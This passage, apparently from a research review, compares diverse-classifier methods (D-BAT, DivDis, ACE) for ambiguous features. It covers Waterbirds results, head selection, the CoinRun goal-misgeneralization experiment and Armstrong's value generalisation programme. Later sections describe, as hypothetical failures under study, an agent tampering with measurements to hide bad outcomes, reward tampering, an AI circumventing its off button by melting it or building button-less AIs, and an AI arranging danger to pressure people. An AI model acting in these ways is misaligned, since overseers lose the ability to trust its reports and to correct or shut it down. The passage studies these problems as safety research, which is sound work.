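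The first classifier therefore splits each conflict cluster in half. If the second gives the opposite answers, it splits the clusters along the same line with the labels swapped. Each classifier is then right about half the conflict cases, whichever coordinate it is scored on, so the pair does no better than two copies of the diagonal classifier even when they disagree perfectly. Daniels and colleagues think this explains D-BAT's low median, because several datasets have features of similar difficulty.

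The training set-up may have added to the problem. D-BAT trains two separate networks, so each got half the batch size and half the total number of passes through the data. The disagreement penalty also had a weight of 0.15 on the completely correlated birds, whereas D-BAT's inventors, Pagliardini and colleagues, had used 0.0001 on the ordinary version of the dataset. The results of Daniels and colleagues therefore reliably show that D-BAT needs careful tuning, but they are a less reliable guide to how well it can perform.

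### Waterbirds with its exceptions left in

Daniels and colleagues tested whether a few exceptions in the labelled set make a method for complete correlation fail. They used the unmodified Waterbirds, where about 5% of the labelled pictures show a bird on the wrong background. The figures are percentages, with ± showing the spread between runs.

| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
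| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with a minimum of 50% has the highest average in every column, but the spreads are large. If they are standard deviations over three runs, as elsewhere in the paper, ACE's 3.2-point lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) of √((2.3² + 8.1²)/3), or 4.9 points, which is larger than the lead itself. With so few runs, a difference should be about three or four times its standard error before anyone relies on it.

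| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE (50%) over DivDis, worst group | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| DivDis over standard training, worst group | 16.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| ACE (50%) over D-BAT, worst group | 37.8 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| ACE (50%) over standard training, worst group | 19.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| ACE (50%) over DivDis, background | 17.8 | 1.0 | 18 |

ACE probably improves on standard training for the worst group, but these results don't show that it beats DivDis at recognising birds. Its clear advantage is in learning the background, which matters for the stated goal of learning both features but doesn't help someone who wants to classify birds.

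The advantage also depends on the minimum share of conflict cases that the method is set to assume. Half the pictures in the Waterbirds unlabelled set are conflict cases, so a minimum of 50% is exactly right. With a minimum of 10%, which is also true but much too low, worst-group accuracy was 53.9%, about the same as with standard training.

D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy on birds, which is hard to reconcile with the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues had reported for the same method on the ordinary version of this dataset. Both teams got about 85% from standard training. Daniels and colleagues kept the settings from their tests on complete correlation, except that they dropped the gradual rise in ACE's minimum, so D-BAT probably ran with the same large penalty weight. Its spread of 19.4 points also suggests that training was unstable.

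DivDis's results also vary between laboratories. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on ordinary Waterbirds when they tuned on that measure, compared with 67.7% here. This 18-point difference is far larger than the one between DivDis and ACE in the table.

#### What the exceptions do to the second head

Both heads had to match the bird labels on all the labelled pictures. For a head learning the background, the exceptions have the wrong labels. A water bird on land, for example, is labelled "water". To see how much this mattered, Daniels and colleagues repeated the test with correct background labels for one of the heads.

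| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-BAT | 89.6 ± 0.8 | 91.8 ± 0.7 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 91.7 ± 1.4 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 87.9 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 2.6 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.5 ± 0.9 | 94.8 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

DivDis's accuracy at identifying the background rose from 72.9% to 92.4%, almost matching ACE's. The wrong labels therefore caused most of its weakness in the original test, and they affected ACE with a minimum of 50% much less. D-BAT improved by 29 points on birds, but its worst-group accuracy was still no higher than that of standard training without background labels.

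A few exceptions don't make ACE or DivDis fail, but unlike reweighting, their disagreement losses don't use the exceptions' labels. JTT, a reweighting method, reached 86.7% in the tests by Lee and colleagues. If the labelled set has exceptions, reweighting is probably worth trying first, provided there are labels to tune it with.

### How much depends on the starting network

Benoit and colleagues, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and IBM, tested DivDis and D-BAT with the inventors' published code and had no method of their own to promote. In one experiment, they used Waterbirds with complete correlation and varied only the network that training started from. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for six of the ten networks. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining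 a network on ImageNet pictures without their labels.

| Starting network | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT, pretrained with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

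With the best network, both methods more than doubled the accuracy of standard training. With others, the gain almost disappeared, and with the ViT pretrained with labels, DivDis did 10 points worse than standard training. The original experiments for both methods used the best network, so their results came from a favourable choice. With the second-best network, accuracy was about 10 points lower for D-BAT and 21 points lower for DivDis.

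A user would struggle to make this choice without labelled conflict cases. ImageNet accuracy would not help, since the MAE network scored highest of those tested and the DINO network, with which DivDis almost completely failed, came third. Accuracy on the labelled set would not help either.

Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap from the original DivDis result of 82.4%. Lee and colleagues had rebuilt Waterbirds from scratch. Benoit and colleagues used a standard public version for both methods, and switched off the random changes that DivDis normally makes to its training pictures because D-BAT doesn't use any.

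In the Office-Home test, networks were trained on product photographs and clip art, then tested on ordinary photographs of objects. The starting network mattered more than the method. Standard training scored between 5.1% and 75.9% depending on the network, while D-BAT never added more than about 6 points. With the best network, the ViT pretrained with labels, D-BAT scored 79.2%, standard training 75.9% and DivDis 70.7%. Office-Home has no known second feature that fits every label, so there may have been little for a second classifier to learn.

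#### What the second classifier learns when it fails

A failed second classifier might give essentially random answers, or it might learn a regular pattern that nobody intended. Benoit and colleagues distinguished these cases with an agreement score. They used the classifier's answers as labels, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on new pictures. Networks agree more when the labels follow a pattern they can learn easily.

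The test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with five classes labelled 1 and the other five labelled 0, and a spurious pattern that matched all these labels. On the unfamiliar pictures, random labels had an agreement score of 0.63 and the true labels had 0.83. The classifiers from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they had learned patterns about as regular as the true one. Yet their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The same happened with two other kinds of network.

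Training classifiers to disagree, combined with a preference for simple patterns, therefore may not produce the feature people had in mind. In the cow example, the second classifier could have learned another regular pattern, such as the brightness of the sky. Pretraining seems to help by changing which patterns are easy to learn. On Waterbirds, the classifiers had high agreement scores with or without pretraining, but only the pretrained ones recognised the birds at all well.

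#### Mix rates and extra classifiers

On digits above vehicles, Benoit and colleagues found a loss of up to 30 points at unsuitable mix rates, even though they used labelled validation pictures to pick the best penalty weight for each mix rate. A badly chosen weight therefore does not explain the loss.

The effect was much smaller on the celebrity faces, where hair colour was the intended feature. For this test, the DivDis classifiers were trained one after the other, as in D-BAT. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

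| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 74.6 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |
| 50% | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |
| 100% | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 |

Each method again did best at the mix rate its loss assumes. But accuracy differed by less than 2 points between rates of 50% and 100%, and at 100% the two methods were nearly equal. Having some conflict cases mattered far more than having the ideal number. The artificial datasets may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a user loses by getting the mix rate wrong, although the average could hide larger drops among the few blond men.

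Extra classifiers did not help D-BAT on Waterbirds, because its third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%, below the 57% of its second. DivDis did not benefit either. Its worst-group accuracy with its second-best network was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. DivDis got worse with far more heads, up to 64, apparently because its penalty averages over all pairs of heads and training no longer reduces that average properly.

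## Choosing between the classifiers

DivDis scores 82.4% on Waterbirds with its better head, but someone first has to identify that head. Both heads fit the labelled photographs, so choosing between them requires other information. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling the photographs on which the heads disagree most, labelling a random sample, or looking at which part of a picture each head uses. If these methods pick the same head, they give the same final accuracy and differ only in how much work they take.

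### Labelling the most contested photographs

Lee and colleagues call the first option active querying and use it for most of their results. It has four steps:

1. Run every unlabelled photograph through all the heads.
2. Score each photograph by the distance between the heads' predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, added up over every pair of heads.
3. Ask a person to label the m photographs with the highest scores.
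4. Keep the head that agrees with the most labels.

Suppose the animal head gives a cow on sand a 0.99 probability of being a cow and the ground head gives it 0.01, so the distance is 0.98. For a cow on grass, both heads give 0.99 and the distance is 0. The 20 conflict cases therefore go to the top of the list. A zoologist who labels the top photograph "cow" keeps the animal head, while the land surveyor from the earlier example labels it "sand" and keeps the ground head.

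Random querying lets people label the photographs before training, because the choice of photographs doesn't depend on the heads. But it wastes labels on photographs that both heads get right. In a large unlabelled set with a mix rate of 20%, a random sample of 18 photographs has a 1.8% chance of containing no conflict case. Someone would then have to guess between the heads, so even with perfect heads they would have a 0.9% chance overall of choosing wrongly. At a mix rate of 1%, the same reliability takes about 390 labels, whereas active querying needs one label at either rate.

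The experiments show a similar gap. On MNIST-CIFAR, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying took about 32. Lee and colleagues also used completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and the celebrity faces to compare DivDis with two methods that train on the new labels. One adds labelled conflict cases to the original training data, and the other retrains only the last layer. DivDis with 4 labels had better worst-group accuracy than either method with 128, and even with random querying it needed fewer labels than they did. Part of this advantage comes from extra data, because DivDis also learned from the unlabelled set and the other two methods did not.

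### Why so few labels are enough

When there are only two possible labels and two heads disagree about a photograph, exactly one head is right, so each label is evidence for one head over the other. The labels are needed only to choose between the heads, not to train the network to recognize cows. Refitting a last layer, by contrast, means setting about a thousand weights from the same few labels. CoinRun, a video game where an agent may have learned either to reach a coin or to run to the right, also requires only a choice between two options.

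The number of labels needed depends on how often the better head is right when the two disagree. If it is right 90% of the time, a majority of five labels picks the wrong head only when at least three of them go against it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%.

| Better head right on | Wrong choice with 1 label | With 5 labels | With 15 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of disagreements | 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.01% |
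| 75% of disagreements | 25% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 60% of disagreements | 40% | 32% | 21% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which may not be true if the five most contested photographs all show the same cow on the same beach.

In the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, one label was enough to choose the right head, which is better than you would expect from this table. DivDis's vehicle head was right about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a digit head. If the two heads disagreed on half the pictures, the vehicle head was right on about 75% of those, so labeling one of them at random would have picked the wrong head one time in four. One label probably sufficed because the ranking starts with the pictures on which both heads are most confident, where the vehicle head was more reliable.

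Lee and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for random querying. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

random photographs, where Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best head and the second best. For the cow example, with two heads, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 1%, this gives 300 labels instead of 18. The guarantee is so much weaker because it has to cover heads that disagree often and make noisy errors. It does show that extra heads are cheap, since 20 heads with the same gap would need only 415 labels. A small gap is expensive, because halving Δ quadruples the number, but then the wrong choice also costs less accuracy.

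#### Choosing the better of two bad heads

Active querying finds the better of the two heads, but that head may still be poor. Suppose the second head uses the ground but reverses its answer whenever there is a fence. The two heads then disagree only on the 20 photographs with fences, of which 16 are ordinary and 4 are conflict cases. The ground head would be right on 16 of those 20, a respectable-looking score of 80%. But both heads are wrong about the 16 conflict cases without fences, and active querying never selects those because the heads agree on them. A random sample of 32 photographs would contain about five of them. Someone with a few labels to spare should therefore probably use some on randomly chosen photographs.

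The votes are a clearer warning if the heads are the two hybrids. The hybrid that requires only one sign of a cow classifies every cow on sand correctly, and the hybrid that requires both signs classifies every camel on grass correctly, so the labels split evenly between them. A near tie after a dozen labels suggests that neither head has learned the intended feature.

### Looking at what each classifier uses

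A person can also compare the heads without any new labels. Grad-CAM draws a heat map over a picture to show which regions mattered most to a classifier's answer. Lee and colleagues applied it to a labelled MNIST-CIFAR picture, on which both heads gave the same answer. One head's map highlighted the digit, and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels referred to vehicles could choose the second head from that one picture, and six more random pictures were just as clear. If a dataset already includes outlines of its objects, as ImageNet and COCO partly do, a program could make the comparison automatically.

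Heat maps work well on MNIST-CIFAR because the two features are in different halves of the picture. But the heat map for a classifier that uses a digit's colour could look like the one for a classifier that uses its shape.

Photographs that the classifiers disagree on can help here, because a person can compare whole pictures. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* with an old and probably untrue story about the Pentagon. In the story, a neural network is trained to detect tanks hidden among trees, then fails on new photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

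For its version, Aligned AI fine-tuned a pretrained image network on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The network separated the training pictures perfectly, but its ranking no longer separated tanks from forests on unlabelled pictures where brightness and tanks went together less often. The company's software produced a second classifier, and the team looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the two disagreed most strongly. The most extreme picture in each direction was enough to show the difference. Presumably one was a tank in poor light and the other an empty forest in sunshine. The second classifier then sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

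Showing a person the pictures on which the classifiers disagree uses much the same ranking as active querying, but the person learns more from it. A label records only which classifier is right about a picture, but someone who looks at the picture may also see why the other one is wrong. With the fence classifier, every photograph in dispute would contain a fence, and someone looking at ten of them would probably notice. Looking at only two pictures can mislead, however, because a sunny forest and a gloomy tank also differ in shadows and sky colour.

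The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper. The tank example is therefore a good illustration of how to choose between two classifiers, but weak evidence that the software reliably produces a good second one.

### Acting without an answer

When nobody can label the contested photographs in time, one option is to average the classifiers' probabilities. With the same probabilities as before, the average is 0.5 for a cow on sand and 0.99 for a cow on grass. The averaged classifier gives confident answers for the 80 ordinary photographs and marks the other 20 as uncertain, so a person can check them later.

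This kept D-BAT's probabilities low on unfamiliar pictures in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. Pagliardini and colleagues had trained the classifiers to disagree on unlabelled pictures from the five remaining CIFAR-10 classes. The test pictures came from another collection, CIFAR-100, so the uncertainty carried over to images outside that training. MC-Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, was often more than 90% confident on the same pictures.

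A second test used blends of a handwritten zero and a handwritten one, computed as t × one + (1 − t) × zero, with t running from −1 to 2. Only t = 0 and t = 1 give real digits, so a good classifier should be confident near those two values and uncertain everywhere else. Ordinary pairs of networks were uncertain only around the boundary between the two classes, and were confident on the unrealistic images with t below 0 or above 1. The D-BAT pairs, which had the digits 2 to 9 as their unlabelled set, were uncertain on those images too. All the pairs classified about 99% of real digits correctly.

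Averaging reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on data with exceptions to the correlation. The averaged D-BAT pair scored 87.5% on ordinary Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, in both cases 1.2 points below the better classifier alone. On Office-Home, the average slightly outperformed the better classifier. When the correlation is complete, averaging two opposed classifiers gives no usable answer on the conflict cases and can only flag them. It also flags only the cases on which the classifiers disagree, so averaging the ground and fence classifiers would needlessly flag 16 ordinary photographs and confidently mislabel the 16 conflict cases without fences.

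#### A cautious mix

An AI system that takes actions can't always leave the contested cases for later. Suppose it has two candidate reward functions, rules that give each outcome a score, and doesn't know which one its makers meant. Armstrong told Filan that it could combine them conservatively, for example by taking the logarithm of each reward and maximising the sum:

R = log R₁ + log R₂.

The logarithm makes each extra unit of a reward worth less than the last, so a large gain on one reward can't easily make up for neglecting the other:

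| R₁ | R₂ | R₁ + R₂ | log R₁ + log R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.01 |

The plain sum scores the three outcomes equally, while the mix scores 5 and 5 highest. In Armstrong's example, an AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos or to make people happy. If it maximised the mix, it would make a great many videos, but there would also be a great many happy people.

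If each reward grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, maximizing the mix puts half the budget into each, even if making one person happy takes a thousand times the resources of making one video. Half the budget therefore goes to something nobody wanted. With 100 candidates, the intended reward would get 1% of the budget, or whatever share its weight in the mix gives it.

Filan objected that some candidates are direct opposites. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. One candidate is that they will always want a high balance. Another is that they will want a high balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one afterward. If the two rewards after that point are x and 10 − x, the mix of their logarithms is highest at x = 5, which leaves the balance halfway for no good reason. If the rewards are x and −x, one of the logarithms is undefined.

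Armstrong agreed that the mix doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and described it as a placeholder for a fuller method. He argued that a sudden reversal would normally leave some trace in what people do and say, so an AI could ignore candidates that reverse without that evidence. He also thought that many of them would cancel out, because for each candidate that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. The average depends on which candidates are included. For X and −X it is zero, as Filan pointed out, but for X, −X and 2X it is two thirds of X. Filan suggested that the AI would need a prior, an initial judgement of how likely each candidate is. Armstrong proposed basing it on simplicity and on the fact that other human values rarely reverse like this. Disagreement methods depend on a similar preference for natural features.

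### Conflicts that people can't easily settle

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in reply to Armstrong. Byrnes was fairly hopeful that an AI could generate several candidates and detect when they conflict, but didn't know what should happen next. An image classifier can show its makers the pictures its candidates disagree on, but a more advanced AI might find that two complicated abstract concepts in its model of the world have diverged, and nobody knows how to write a program that turns this into a question a person could answer.

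An AI that wanted to learn what people would prefer in the ambiguous case might be able to work out how to ask. But that relies on the AI already having a good motive, so asking would not protect against a bad one. The system could instead avoid any action on which its candidate classifiers conflict. Byrnes thinks this could leave it doing nothing at all, and that its makers would then probably reduce its caution until it became useful, without knowing whether it was still cautious enough to be safe.

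Armstrong partly concedes this. He told Filan that asking a person is a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people, and that it ultimately won't work. One alternative is to idealise human feedback, which is itself a form of extrapolation. He thinks the harder part is getting the right extension onto the list at all, and that most of the problem is already solved if an AI is unsure whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. That seems fair when the candidates are as easy to describe as these. If nobody can tell them apart, having the right one on the list helps only through something like the cautious mix.

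Some concepts, such as Armstrong's example of liberty, may also have no single right extension. Two people could label the same contested case differently without either making a mistake, and the "most accurate" classifier would then depend on who did the labelling. A majority of five labels would only reflect the opinions of those labellers. Armstrong doesn't think this has to end badly, because many different balances between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds. Similarly, most people have never settled how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but few of their possible answers lead to a world without art or without people.

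The number of candidates also grows with the number of features. Suppose F two-valued features all match the labels, and every combination of them occurs in the unlabelled set. There are F classifiers that each use one feature, but many more that use some rule combining them:

| Features | One-feature classifiers | Labels to choose among them | All rules that fit the labels | Labels to choose among them |
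| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 64 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16,384 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2¹⁰²² | 1,022 |

The labels columns assume perfect classifiers and well-chosen inputs, so that each label can rule out about half the remaining candidates. DivDis's ranking helps choose such inputs. With four heads, an input that splits them two against two has four disagreeing pairs, while a split of three against one has three, so the even splits come first. But the ranking doesn't account for whether the next input splits the heads in a new way. If the three possible even splits are equally common, two labels identify the right head two thirds of the time, and four labels identify it 96% of the time.

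The number of labels needed grows very slowly for one-feature classifiers, but for arbitrary rules people would have to label every combination missing from the labelled set, even if they had a list of candidates. Armstrong replied to Filan that the space of possible extensions is "always huge and growing" but the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He said that physicists describe a room full of atoms without tracking each one, and that statistical combinations might make it possible to describe values in a similar way.

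## From image labels to rewards and values

A classifier only gives answers, but many AI systems also act. They learn what to aim for from a reward, a number that scores how well things turned out. Two goals can earn the same rewards throughout training, just as two features can fit the same labels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested whether ACE could separate two such goals in a video game.

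### A coin that is always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. An agent is a program that picks an action at every time step, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. The level ends when the agent takes the coin or touches an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

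Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were trained on such levels and then tested with the coin in random places. The agents could still reach the end of the level, but they often missed the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues describe this failure with two reward functions. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. In the training levels, the agent's behaviour is close to optimal for both. In the new levels, it is still close to optimal for R′ but far from optimal for R. An agent that became clumsy in new levels would not be an example of this failure, because it would do badly on both.

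Designers who foresee the problem can prevent it by varying the training levels. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became rarer as the coin was placed randomly in more of the training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere. Both remedies in effect add labelled conflict cases, because the agent then earns its reward away from the wall. Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn the difference between the coin and the wall from levels without any rewards.

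### Two reward functions from 50 levels

They treated the reward as a label. Each input consists of the last two frames of the game, which show how things are moving, and a bar whose shade of grey encodes the agent's action. The label records whether the agent earned a reward at that moment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin on the right, and record which moments earned a reward.
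2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly right and receiving no rewards. Save the frames from the first 50 steps of each level.
3. Use ACE to learn two reward functions that fit the recorded rewards but differ on the new frames.
4. Either keep both functions and maximise their average, or show a person one high-scoring image for each and ask which is right.
5. Train the agent further on levels with a random coin, using the learned function in place of a real reward.

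One of the learned functions corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The 50 levels provide at most 2,500 moments, and probably only a small share of these show the agent touching the coin or standing at the wall. ACE therefore seems to have worked with few conflict cases, although the paper doesn't report a mix rate.

The agent that maximises the average is a simple version of the cautious mix from the previous section. It doesn't need logarithms because neither reward can exceed 1. The agent earns 0.5 for only getting the coin or only reaching the wall, and 1 for doing both, so it can't make up for neglecting one goal by doing more of the other.

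Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The baseline agent picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

| Agent | Got the coin | Points above the baseline | Reduction in missed coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
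| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The coin often lies on the way to the right, so even random moves reach it in more than half the levels. The standard agent's 59.13% is therefore mostly accidental. Armstrong and colleagues think its small lead over the baseline comes from avoiding obstacles and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another, monsters stand beyond the coin, and the standard agent stays on the left while the ACE agent goes straight for the coin.

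With 50,000 test levels, the chance error in each score is only about 0.2 points. But each agent has only one score, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The paper's "more than four-fold improvement" compares 16.20 points above the baseline with 3.63. The agent still misses the coin in 28% of levels, compared with 41% for the standard agent.

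It is unclear how many of the remaining misses come from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. It would help to know how often an agent gets the coin when it trains with the true reward on levels with randomly placed coins. The game's designers found that their algorithms learned to play almost perfectly with enough levels and training, so that rate is probably well above 72%.

The ACE agent also practiced for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, while the standard agent did not. That is 0.05% of the 200 million steps in standard training, so it probably explains little of the gain. In a cleaner test, the standard agent would have had the same practice with "go right" as its reward.

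According to the paper's abstract, the method uses no new reward information. This is strictly true only of the agent that averages the two rewards, because the best agent got one bit of information from a person. The averaging agent may also have had a harder task. If taking the coin ends the level, as in the original game, the agent has to run to the wall first and then come back for the coin, which gives it more chances to die.

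CoinRun is easier than most goals people might give an AI, because a single frame usually shows whether the agent has reached the coin or the wall. But unlike the image tests, the experiment trains an agent to seek out situations that score highly on a learned reward, including any that are scored too highly. The agent can therefore encounter errors more often than a classifier with the same error rate would. A hundred thousand steps is a light test of this, and with longer training the agent might have found ways to earn the learned reward without getting the coin.

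### Good outcomes and good measurements

An AI's makers often can't directly observe whether it did what they wanted, so they rely on measurements. Daniels and colleagues tested whether ACE could distinguish good outcomes from bad outcomes that the measurements show as good. They used a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, in which an agent sometimes interferes with the measurements to hide a bad outcome.

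The benchmark has the same structure as the cow photographs:

| | Photographs | Measurement test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended feature | The animal | Whether the outcome is good |
| Spurious feature | The ground | Whether all the measurements are positive |
| Labelled set | Cows on grass, camels on sand | Trusted examples, whose measurements are always accurate |
| Unlabelled set | All four combinations | Untrusted examples, some with tampering |
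| Conflict cases | Cows on sand, camels on grass | Bad outcomes that measure as good |

The two features can disagree in only one direction, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE to produce only that pattern of disagreement. The pattern also determines in advance which head to keep, since the head for real outcomes should output "bad" whenever the two disagree. Choosing a head in CoinRun required a human label, but no label is needed here because knowledge of how tampering works provides the same information.

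The researchers ran the test on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They used small language models with 350 million and 1 billion weights. The score is again the AUC, measured on a balanced set of real and fake good outcomes.

A probe that looks for evidence of tampering scored highest on both datasets, at 0.985 and 0.961. ACE was within one point of it on Diamond in a Vault. ACE beat DivDis, especially on Generated Stories, and DivDis beat the remaining methods from the benchmark. The probe has an advantage because it uses the separate measurements of the untrusted examples, which can contain traces of failed tampering. ACE and DivDis ignore those measurements, so they might still work against an agent that left no such traces, though the experiment didn't test one.

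Daniels and colleagues set ACE's minimum to 10%, which suited the data well because about 10% of the untrusted outcomes were fake positives. The untrusted examples were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so ACE's heads could have learned to disagree on hard examples instead of tampered ones, much like the fence classifier. The high scores suggest this wasn't a serious problem here, but it could be on other data.

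The ranking is more informative than the exact scores. The original benchmark reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the probe, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the starting models explain why the two papers' scores differ. They warn against comparing scores between the papers.

### Alignment as a problem of extending concepts

Armstrong argues that model splintering underlies most failures of AI alignment. Nobody can define words such as "money", "human" or "suffering" precisely enough to cover every possible future, so an AI will eventually face situations where the definition it learned no longer fits. He describes several familiar failures in this way:

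| Failure | What fails to extend |
| --- | --- |
| Goodhart's problem, in which a measure stops tracking the goal once someone optimises it | The measure, which was reliable only before anyone optimised it |
| Reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal | The link between the signal and the quality of the AI's work |
| Adversarial examples, inputs that an opponent designs to fool an AI | The link between the features the AI uses and the concept behind them |
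| Perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the words of a goal but not its intent | Much the same link, except that the AI finds the loophole itself |

He thinks powerful AI makes the problem worse because optimisation leads towards the situations where definitions fail. If a measure and a goal normally move together, the easiest way to push the measure to an extreme may be to find a case where they don't.

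He also argues that alignment can't easily be divided into smaller problems. One attempt is to design an AI that is exactly indifferent to whether people press its off button. Such an AI wouldn't resist, but it might melt down the button for its metal, or build other AIs that have no button. Preventing this would require the AI to understand what the button is for and weigh that against its other aims, which again means extending a concept.

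A similar problem arises when an AI asks people for guidance, because they should answer freely but it isn't always clear what counts as pressure. Telling someone that their child is in danger puts great pressure on them, but they would want an AI to tell them if it were true. They would not want the AI to arrange the danger, or to let it develop so that the warning would influence them.

The argument describes these failures persuasively, but they may not have a common solution. A fence in a photograph and an AI that controls its own reward signal can both make a learned concept fail, but researchers can collect more photographs with fences, not examples from futures that don't yet exist. Armstrong acknowledges that grouping the failures is a judgement call, and in *Value generalisation theory of change* he proposes to test the grouping by trying it. If it is wrong, he expects the project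 to split into unrelated problems.

### The value generalisation programme

Armstrong's plan for that test is the *Value Generalisation Program*, which he set out in a series of posts in August 2026. It aims for what he calls explicit generalisation, in which an AI has a built-in method for extending its values. In naive generalisation, by contrast, an AI applies its old concepts unchanged to new cases, and in guided generalisation, people keep correcting it. The programme has three stages:

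1. Recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters for values.
2. Find the features and values that bear on it.
3. Weigh them and reach a decision, with less and less help from people.

The first stage is harder than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because almost every situation is new in some respect. A camel photographed from an odd angle is unfamiliar, but nobody needs to reconsider what "camel" means. Disagreement between classifiers is a promising way to find the inputs that need a decision, since there is nothing to decide when all the classifiers agree. But the existing methods need an unlabelled set that already contains conflict cases, and an AI in a new situation may have no similar cases in its data.

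For the second stage, an AI has to identify what to ask. In CoinRun, two images were enough to make the choice clear, because the person could see the coin and the wall. Armstrong wants an AI that can explain an unfamiliar situation well enough for a person to judge it. He argues that such an AI would already be useful, because it could stop when it became uncertain instead of continuing until it failed. The third stage would have to go beyond the cautious mix.

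Armstrong expects the programme to make AI more capable as well as safer. Scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful, as they did with vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. But an AI that aims to prevent suffering can't drop "suffering" when its model of the world changes, so it has to find the concept's nearest equivalent. He therefore considers extending values strictly harder than extending factual concepts, and expects a method for extending values to help with factual concepts too.

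Given this risk, he wants to develop the method early, while AI systems are weaker and easier to control. He would prefer to do so in a company whose independent ethics board owned the technology and could block dangerous uses. He concedes that the board would have little power if staff could move to a partner organisation and continue the work there. He hasn't published all the details of the plan, so outsiders can't test the method yet.

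### Would a capable AI notice the problem itself?

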